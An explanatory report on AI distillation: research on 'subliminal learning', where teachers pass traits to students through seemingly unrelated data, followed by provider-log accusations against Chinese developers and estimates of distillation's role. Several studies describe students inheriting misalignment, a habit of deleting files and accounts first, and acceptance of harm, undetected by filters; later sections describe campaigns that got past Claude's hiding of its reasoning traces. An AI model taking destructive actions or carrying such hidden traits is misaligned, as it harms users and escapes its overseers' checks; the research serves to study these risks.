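Student models tend not to learn refusals because their training data contains no sign of them. But some traits do pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to favour owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that was not in the required number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When they asked the copy about its favourite animal, it chose owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning, an effect they call subliminal learning.

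The same thing happened with more worrying traits. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. A student trained on its maths reasoning traces also became misaligned, even though the researchers kept only traces that were correct and appeared harmless. They could not find the trait by reading the data, and the language models they used as checkers could not detect it reliably. Nature published a peer-reviewed version in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to the journal's summary on Nature Asia, the traits were simple and the mechanism remains unclear.

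Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. In a simplified version, the teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's extra training moves its weights by a small amount Δ. On any given input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's output, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

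Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result cannot be negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Usually it moves a little closer, and it may pick up other changes from the teacher's training. In a small demonstration, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any digits in training or any of the teacher's scores for them. This goes further than Hinton and colleagues' experiment, in which the student had never seen a 3 but did receive the teacher's probabilities for "3".

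The argument depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Otherwise, their outputs differ for many reasons besides Δ, and moving the student's weights by Δ would have a different effect. In the experiments, number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed on an animal preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

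Other researchers have mostly confirmed this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Olmo and Qwen models in either direction. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found some transfer between different models, but much less than between copies of the same model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for subliminal learning. They ran many experiments with small models, mostly of 160 million parameters, and counted how often a student ended up preferring the chosen animal more strongly than every comparison student did.

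| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Typical gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last two rows correspond to a company that distils Claude into its own base model. Its model would probably pick up very little through this kind of hidden signal, at least if larger models behave the same way. The risk is greater when a company distils its own models, or when two companies start from the same open-weight base.

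### Unsafe habits in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a destructive habit can pass from one model to another through distillation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as reading files or producing reports. They discarded every plan that mentioned a destructive action and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

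The researchers then gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder step. It chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. This average is imprecise because the three training runs varied widely (8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%). It is also lower than the rate in their first evaluation, which used only 20 tasks.

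Part of this effect came from the format of the training data. The teacher's plans were short and went straight to an action, so a student could learn to act without investigating. To measure this, the researchers trained a second teacher in the same format to choose reversible actions. Its student chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time. In another test, the first teacher's student could investigate before acting, and its actions took effect. It irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the second teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model. The first teacher's student still obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things in nearly every case.

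Stricter filtering did not stop the trait from transferring. A language model searched 1,200 of the remaining plans for destructive intent and removed only one. Dang and colleagues suggest that the first filter may even have contributed to the transfer. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks survived may have revealed something about the teacher, even though each surviving plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the trait still transferred.

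The tendency to choose destructive actions first transferred less reliably to another model family. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher did so 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2% before training, but in one of three runs the rate fell.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a trait can cross between model families. Tang and Yen trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when pursuing a business goal, and another to avoid it. They had both versions answer ordinary science and maths questions, kept only correct answers to the same set of questions, and used these to train students built on models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM.

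All three students moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. In a test of management decisions, the IBM student avoided the harmful option 51.5% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, and 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The Alibaba student's figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. When the teachers were Mistral models, the effect was weaker, and the IBM student showed almost none.

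Most of the difference between the IBM students came from the about 2% of positions in the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "hold". When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap shrank by 59%. Ordinary prose may carry traits between model families better than number sequences do, because word choices have similar associations in different models.

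These results complicate the claim that safeguards do not transfer. Students picked up caution as well as recklessness from their teachers, and students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. But their refusals of openly harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. A company that distils a cautious closed model might therefore get some of the model's caution in making decisions but few of its refusals.

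Later safety training only partly removed the teacher's influence. After being trained to prefer safer responses, the students avoided harm more often, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than students of the original Qwen model.

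## What the AI companies' logs show

The researchers in these experiments knew what each student model had trained on, but outsiders rarely know that about a commercial model. Most of the evidence that one company has distilled another's model therefore comes from the teacher's owner, which can search its own logs. These contain the text of requests and replies, along with details such as the time, account, network address and payment method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each described what they found in their logs, but none has published the logs.

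### DeepSeek and OpenAI

The longest-running dispute began in autumn 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, according to Bass and Ghaffary's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor, reportedly notified OpenAI. The article relies on sources who asked not to be named, and the researchers believed only that those taking the data "may be linked" to DeepSeek.

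The public learned of this in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft, OpenAI investigate China's DeepSeek over data breach* reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had relied on OpenAI's models. OpenAI published no logs to support this. The timing was suggestive, since OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so a distiller would normally have seen only its step-by-step answers. According to Fortune (2025), those answers might be enough to help train a rival, and OpenAI could find it hard to prove that anyone had used them.

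During peer review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company writes that it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. It adds that it did not intentionally include OpenAI's text in the last phase of this training.

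The rest of the paper is consistent with the denial. DeepSeek built R1's first reasoning examples from the traces of R1-Zero, which had learned by trial and error, and human annotators and another DeepSeek model cleaned them up. If that is accurate, DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's traces for this step. But it did not publish the training data, so the referees could not verify the account. The denial also covers only reasoning examples, not the writing and translation examples in R1's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek reused from an earlier model.

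OpenAI renewed the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) says that OpenAI made the memo public. OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that masked their source, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appeared in The News. OpenAI also complained of networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026).

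The memo is stronger evidence than the anonymous reports of 2025 because OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees under its own name. But Bloomberg's report on the memo doesn't include the number of accounts or queries. APIs are designed to let users collect outputs with code, so the accusation depends on what OpenAI inferred about the employees' purpose. The memo also concerns the training of R1's successor rather than R1. People at DeepSeek probably queried OpenAI's models and tried to hide it, but no published evidence connects those queries to R1's training data.

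### The February 2026 disclosures

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's memo, describes one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises. The range of questions suggested to Google that the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

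A campaign of this size does not have to come from a large company. Muennighoff and colleagues put 59,000 questions to a Gemini model for an academic paper. Google attributes the attempts it has seen to private companies and researchers around the world, but names none of them. In written testimony to the House committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless cited Google's report to support his statement that Google and other American developers had accused Chinese companies. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the report as a self-assessment that frames Google as both the victim and the hero.

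Anthropic went further on 23 February by naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says it identified each with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted the company's published product plans.

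The DeepSeek accounts sent requests in coordinated patterns and shared payment methods. They asked Claude to grade answers, reconstruct the reasoning behind finished ones, and find censorship-safe ways to answer politically sensitive questions. Anthropic listed DeepSeek first even though it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Interconnects attributes this to DeepSeek being the best-known name in the United States, and suspects that a small team sent the requests without most of DeepSeek's training staff knowing.

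### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic published a much larger set of figures on 10 September, when it reported that it had caught seven Chinese developers distilling Claude since February. The table combines both sets of figures, with daily averages calculated from the totals.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed in February** | | | | |
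| DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Unknown | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Unknown | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | Unknown | Coding by agents, tool use |
| **Disclosed in September** | | | | |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for software engineering and long tasks |
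| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces, partly from relayed customer requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning of collected traces, grading, task writing |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replays of its own users' conversations and coding sessions |

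The totals are a poor way to rank these companies, because they cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, and Anthropic gave no dates for the February figures. DeepSeek's September total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Extrapolating DeepSeek's two-week total to a year would also be unreliable, since Anthropic may have picked an unusually busy period. DeepSeek's increase from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million could reflect more distillation, better detection, or a different way of choosing what to count.

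Anthropic's figure for Alibaba also grew between disclosures. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in a June letter that Alibaba had nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The September total covers an overlapping period and is five times as large. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a busy July could account for much of the increase, but Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba after the letter.

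An exchange may not produce a usable training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. Another developer, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 requests to test ways of making Claude reveal its reasoning, and the vast majority failed.

Zhipu also sought a dangerous skill directly, whereas the student model in the chemistry experiment had to learn one from harmless answers. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public collections of software flaws, had another American company's model solve them, and used Claude mainly to grade the solutions.

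Sokhansanj had seen no evidence that distillers could obtain full reasoning traces, but the September report says that some did. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got past the control that hides Claude's traces, and that Alibaba made Claude write its reasoning into its answers. Anthropic has not published samples that would let outsiders compare the extracted text with the original traces.

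### Proxy resellers and relayed requests

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there need an intermediary to use it. Proxy resellers, also called transfer stations, sell this access. They open large numbers of accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and send their customers' requests through these accounts. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

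Several developers can share a reseller, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an account. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

A reseller can keep and sell copies of everything that passes through it. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it bought from data vendors. If a company only buys transcripts, the provider's logs contain no requests from it. Anthropic probably found out about SenseTime because SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor its training runs.

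Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to harvest such transcripts. Its published argument for this motive is weak. It points out that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none from MiniMax or other Chinese companies. But customers in China can get Chinese models without a reseller, so a reseller that only wanted to make money would probably offer the same selection. Anthropic does not explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

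Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also obtained transcripts by passing their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. It presented Claude's answers to customers as the work of its own Kimi model and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek relayed requests from selected users who had reached its models through other companies' coding tools. Xiaomi saved its users' sessions and replayed them through Claude to generate training data, but did not show those users Claude's answers.

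Real requests are valuable to a distiller because they reflect what customers want a model to do. Relaying them also sent customers' data to a company the customers had not chosen. Caixin made this the headline of its coverage, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The text that reached Anthropic included working login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the relaying.

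Relaying also makes it harder to judge how good Chinese models are. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that if Claude wrote some of Kimi's answers, users' opinions of those answers partly reflect Claude's ability. The size of the effect depends on what share of its traffic Moonshot relayed, which can't be calculated from the 300,000 requests without a total. Where a developer has published a model's weights, testers can avoid the problem by downloading them and running the model themselves.

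### How much text the distillers collected

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers usually measure training data in tokens. To convert one into the other, Interconnects assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. In the February disclosure, Moonshot and MiniMax together had 16.4 million exchanges:

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

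For comparison, DeepSeek used about 4.3 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the examples averaged 5,355 tokens. If the assumption about length is right, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 38 to 95 times as many tokens.

The assumed 10,000 tokens of new text per exchange may well be too high. A coding agent typically works in many small steps. At each step it sends the model the whole history of the task and gets back a fairly short reply, so the new text per exchange could be far below that figure. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed length.

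| Tokens per exchange | Total for 16.4 million exchanges | Compared with DeepSeek's 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 263 | 4.3 billion | The same |
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 4 times |
| 5,355 (average in DeepSeek's data) | 88 billion | 20 times |
| 10,000 | 164 billion | 38 times |
| 25,000 | 410 billion | 95 times |

Even if the replies averaged only a couple of paragraphs, the two companies would have collected as much text as DeepSeek used to bring a 32-billion-parameter student close to R1 in competition maths. They therefore probably had enough text, and the choice of questions and the amount of reasoning in the answers would have mattered more. Interconnects makes a similar comparison with Olmo 3, whose developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens and could reasonably have used ten times as many. It concludes that the Claude data could meaningfully improve a model's later training,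 but doubts that the data was crucial.

Alibaba's later campaign was even larger. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, it would have collected almost 30 billion tokens on its busiest day, about seven times as many as DeepSeek collected in total.

The same method puts DeepSeek's original 150,000 exchanges with Claude at 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, because 150,000 examples are barely enough for a substantial experiment. That is probably right, but a small number of examples doesn't by itself rule out a large effect. Muennighoff and colleagues' student model gained 23 points on the AIME from 1,000 traces. DeepSeek had less to gain from each exchange because its models, unlike that student before its training, could already reason at length, and because some of the exchanges were for grading or for politically sensitive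 answers.

### How far to trust the accusations

Anthropic has good evidence that somebody was collecting Claude's answers on a huge scale. It has the requests and the replies, and Alibaba's requests all included the same added instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer. Few ordinary products would need that instruction in millions of requests.

The evidence about who was collecting is less certain, because resellers mix their customers' traffic and outsiders cannot check the details that Anthropic relied on. Many of the relayed requests also came from people using third-party routing services, which stand between a customer and the model's developer. In principle, a dishonest service could send a request meant for Kimi to Claude without Moonshot's knowledge. It would normally have little reason to, since Claude usually costs more, but stolen accounts could make it cheap. Anthropic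 presumably ruled this out, though it has not published the evidence. Its case against DeepSeek has some support from OpenAI, which accused the same company based on its own logs.

Both accusers have a commercial interest in the matter. They charge for their best models, while DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers offer theirs without a subscription. Taipei Times describes this as a possible threat to the American companies' business. Anthropic also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. But the September report is embarrassing for Anthropic, which by its own count answered more than 151 million requests in three months from a company it bars from using Claude.

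The accused companies have said little. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. In June, Alibaba had not responded to Chen and Zhang (2026) when they asked about the letter to senators. Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng calling the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named less than three months later.

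The Chinese government has said more. On 9 September its Commerce Ministry called American allegations of industrial-scale distillation groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry was responding to a US government advisory, and Anthropic's report came out the next day. The ministry also defended distillation as common practice, but that does not address the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts.

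In July, American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some drew attention to the model's technical innovations. In its September report, Anthropic partly answers them by describing Moonshot's collection of Claude's output from May to July. But K3 was public by 23 July, so at least the last of that output came too late to train it, and Anthropic does not say which of Moonshot's models used the rest.

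Anthropic says that the traces Alibaba collected helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider can't normally tell from its logs which models its outputs were used to train, but Alibaba also used Claude to develop its own training systems, and Anthropic may have been able to tell from those requests.

Even then, logs cannot show how much a finished model gained, because measuring that would require comparing Qwen with a version trained without Claude's text. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the report gives no figures.

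Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* concedes that a campaign's benefit is hard to measure from outside and probably varies with the skill being copied and the distiller's ability to use the data. It still argues that the February disclosures justify trade restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The legal test it cites requires reasonable cause to believe that a company acted against American security or foreign policy interests. Logs can help to meet that test because it concerns what the companies did and does not require proof that their models improved.

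## How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Estimates of how much distillation improved the Chinese companies' models vary widely because the improvement can't be measured from logs. American security agencies describe distillation as the core of Chinese AI development, while some researchers who train models themselves think Chinese companies could lose access to American models with only a brief delay.

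### The American government's claims

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September as AA26-251A, makes the strongest claim. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how six companies develop AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). According to the agencies, these companies have collected billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and distillation has considerably cut the time and money they need to train a leading model.

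The agencies infer that distillation is "core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a company can put a lot of effort into collecting data that improves its models only modestly. Access through shared subscriptions and resellers is also cheap compared with buying chips, so a company could use it heavily without depending on it much. In the published advisory, the agencies do not estimate how much worse any of the six companies' models would have been without American outputs.

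The U.S. agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data DeepSeek got through distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no independent accounting. Access fees alone would probably not change the figure much. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000. The omission is far larger if the agencies mean what American companies spent developing the teacher models, but that spending doesn't measure how much DeepSeek's models gained from distillation.

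Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they give. They also list GPT-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models Moonshot distilled. These problems don't cast much doubt on the finding that Chinese companies distilled American models, which the American companies' own logs support. But they suggest that the agencies did not carefully trace which outputs went into which model, and a claim about how much distillation contributed needs that kind of evidence.

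The White House had been more cautious about the results in April. Kratsios's memo to government departments, NSTM-4 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026), described distilled models as seeming comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports his view that the copiers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American AI. According to Axios, he also wrote that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

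The memo and the advisory can both be true. Suppose an American model scores 80 on some test, and a Chinese company could reach 50 with its own methods but reaches 70 with distillation. Distillation has then closed two thirds of the gap, and the Chinese model still falls short. But the memo would also be true if the company could have reached 68 by itself and distillation had added only 2 points. We can therefore infer very little from the remaining gap about how much distillation contributed.

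How much progress needs explaining is somewhat disputed. If Chinese models match American ones only on selected benchmarks, the gap has narrowed less than it seems, whatever the cause. Interconnects argues that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes their models look a bit closer to American ones than they are.

In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reached a conclusion close to the agencies', finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. These companies can explain why Americans use Chinese models, but they probably know little about how Chinese developers trained them. The committees also received classified briefings and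 drew on the September advisory, so their finding is only partly independent of the advisory.

### The view from China and the talks in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Americans warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

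A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters names none of the three and gives no figures from them. The two accounts may both be right, for example if distillation accounted for 30% of the improvement and no other factor for more than 20%.

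Documents that Reuters reviewed show that the practice is common. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers said they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan said they used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents on programming problems. GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, and both projects concerned fairly narrow skills.

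The review is therefore good evidence that distillation is routine in China, but much weaker evidence that China's best models depend on it. It may also miss the cases that matter most, because a company using false accounts has good reason not to disclose that in a paper or patent.

Chinese policy encourages distillation too. In January, eight government agencies published measures for AI in manufacturing that support it, although the documents Reuters saw don't instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the September advisory, which says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness is a weaker claim than direction.

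China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless, accused the United States of a double standard, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese AI companies on this pretext, Chen and Li report in the state-run Global Times. In the reported reply, the ministry did not say how much Chinese models had gained from distillation. It had said in July that many American AI companies also used Chinese models for distillation. If so, distillation would narrow the gap only to the extent that Chinese companies gained more from it than American companies did.

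Outsiders have looked for signs of this exchange in the models' writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, mentions comparisons of the words and phrases that different models overuse, which could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. But Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and it is unsure how much weight to give such evidence. Even a reliable match would only suggest where some of a model's training text came from, not how much that text improved the model.

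### Epoch AI's estimate in computing power

In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to express the benefit of distillation as a saving in computing power. It noted that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and asked whether companies with a tenth of the computing power could make up the difference. A more efficient method helps them catch up only if they gain more from it than their richer rivals do.

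Epoch AI doubted that poorer companies would find new ideas faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and the richest companies can outbid others for researchers. It also doubted that copying published ideas would be enough, since richer companies can copy them too. It considered distillation the most promising explanation, because a company that already has the strongest model has less to learn from others. Epoch AI based its estimate on three comparisons.

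| Comparison | Apparent saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen2.5 models | Several times less pretraining compute for the same GPQA score, and hundreds of times less or more for the same score on the maths test MATH | Only two tests, with very different results |
| Olmo 3 against the best open models of its size | A sixth of the training tokens | Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training |
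| OpenAI's mini models against its full-size ones | Perhaps several times fewer parameters, for slightly lower scores on various benchmarks | OpenAI had the teachers' weights, and the sizes are guesses based on the models' speed |

The R1 comparison is more relevant to API distillation than Epoch AI realised. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the student models learned from R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned them on written examples, as an API customer could if the API supplied full reasoning traces. The comparison therefore probably overstates what a distiller gains from a model that hides its traces.

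The mini models are a poorer guide. OpenAI had the teachers' weights and could choose training data that suited both teacher and student. Epoch AI notes that human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but such votes can be misleading. In 2023, crowd workers also liked imitations of ChatGPT that had learned its style but almost none of its knowledge. Epoch AI also says that small models often do worse at recalling facts.

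The savings are also in different units. The computing power for a training run is roughly

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Cutting either to a sixth while leaving the other alone cuts C to a sixth. But a student with fewer parameters may need more text to reach the same score, and then its saving in computing power is smaller than its saving in size.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy and tentatively concludes from it that distillation could cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be much greater for a company that wants only a narrow skill.

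This estimate gives distillation a large role, even though it sounds sceptical. Models tend to improve by roughly the same amount each time their computing power is multiplied by a given factor, so it makes sense to measure a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. If distillation reduces the computing power needed by a factor of s, it offsets log(s) / log(10) of the gap.

| Saving from distillation | Gap that remains | Share of the tenfold gap offset |
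|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 times | 30% |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 48% |
| 5 times | 2 times | 70% |
| 10 times | None | 100% |

A three- to fivefold saving would offset about 50% to 70% of the handicap. That would be enough for the US official to call distillation the main reason the gap narrowed, though it would not let a Chinese company catch up.

The calculation is too generous in one respect, because it treats a saving on one training run as a saving on the whole budget. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Suppose final training runs take up 30% of a company's budget and distillation makes them five times cheaper. The company still needs 76% of its old budget, so its total costs fall by a factor of only 1.3. The true saving is probably larger, since a company that can copy a skill may need fewer experiments to learn how to train it. But Epoch AI found that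 MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so distillation has not removed most of that cost.

### The sceptics and the September figures

Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, doubted that the distillation Anthropic disclosed in February was crucial to the Chinese companies' later training. He described the benefits of distillation as very uneven. A company that lacks a good training process for some skill can gain a lot by distilling the best model at that skill, but it may gain little in other areas. Claude was valuable to distill at the time because no other model quite matched it at carrying out tasks as an agent, but Lambert expected other models to catch up within months.

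That assessment rested partly on how little data some companies had collected, above all DeepSeek with its 150,000 exchanges. The campaigns have since grown too large to dismiss on those grounds. By July, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek was collecting more than five times that number every day. Over three months, Alibaba collected about nine times as much as the February disclosure had reported for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. These counts leave out conversations that companies buy from third parties, a practice that *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes as harder to stop than direct collection.

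Nine times as much text does not bring nine times the benefit, though. Olmo 3, for example, had gained nearly all it could from imitation after one stage of training. Zhipu also used much of its access to clean text it already had. Anthropic's report that several companies got Claude's reasoning probably matters more than the totals. In August, Lambert acknowledged that Chinese companies were extracting reasoning from American APIs and using it in fine-tuning, and suggested that this is why the output of some Chinese models identifies them as Claude.

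Lambert's main argument still largely holds after the September figures, because more of a teacher's text still can't replace reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts. The figures fit less well with his claim that having the strongest American models grade a student's work would bring little improvement and cost too much. Zhipu used Claude as a grader, and a small student model in Hong and colleagues' experiment improved greatly when GPT-5.2 supplied the criteria and grades. Stolen or shared accounts would also make grading much cheaper. Grading now looks more useful than Lambert suggested, though results from a small student may not carry over to a leading model.

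Lambert and the government also disagree about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI likewise say Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. Lambert replied to such claims in August that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

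Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on their thousand examples in less than an hour, so a short interval doesn't rule out training on Fable's answers. But so much other training follows this step that a company that received better examples late would have to repeat much of the work to benefit fully. Moonshot may also have collected the data for K3 and got little out of it, in which case the agencies would be right about the collection and Lambert about the effect. Settling this would require the dates of Moonshot's training runs, which the agencies do not give.

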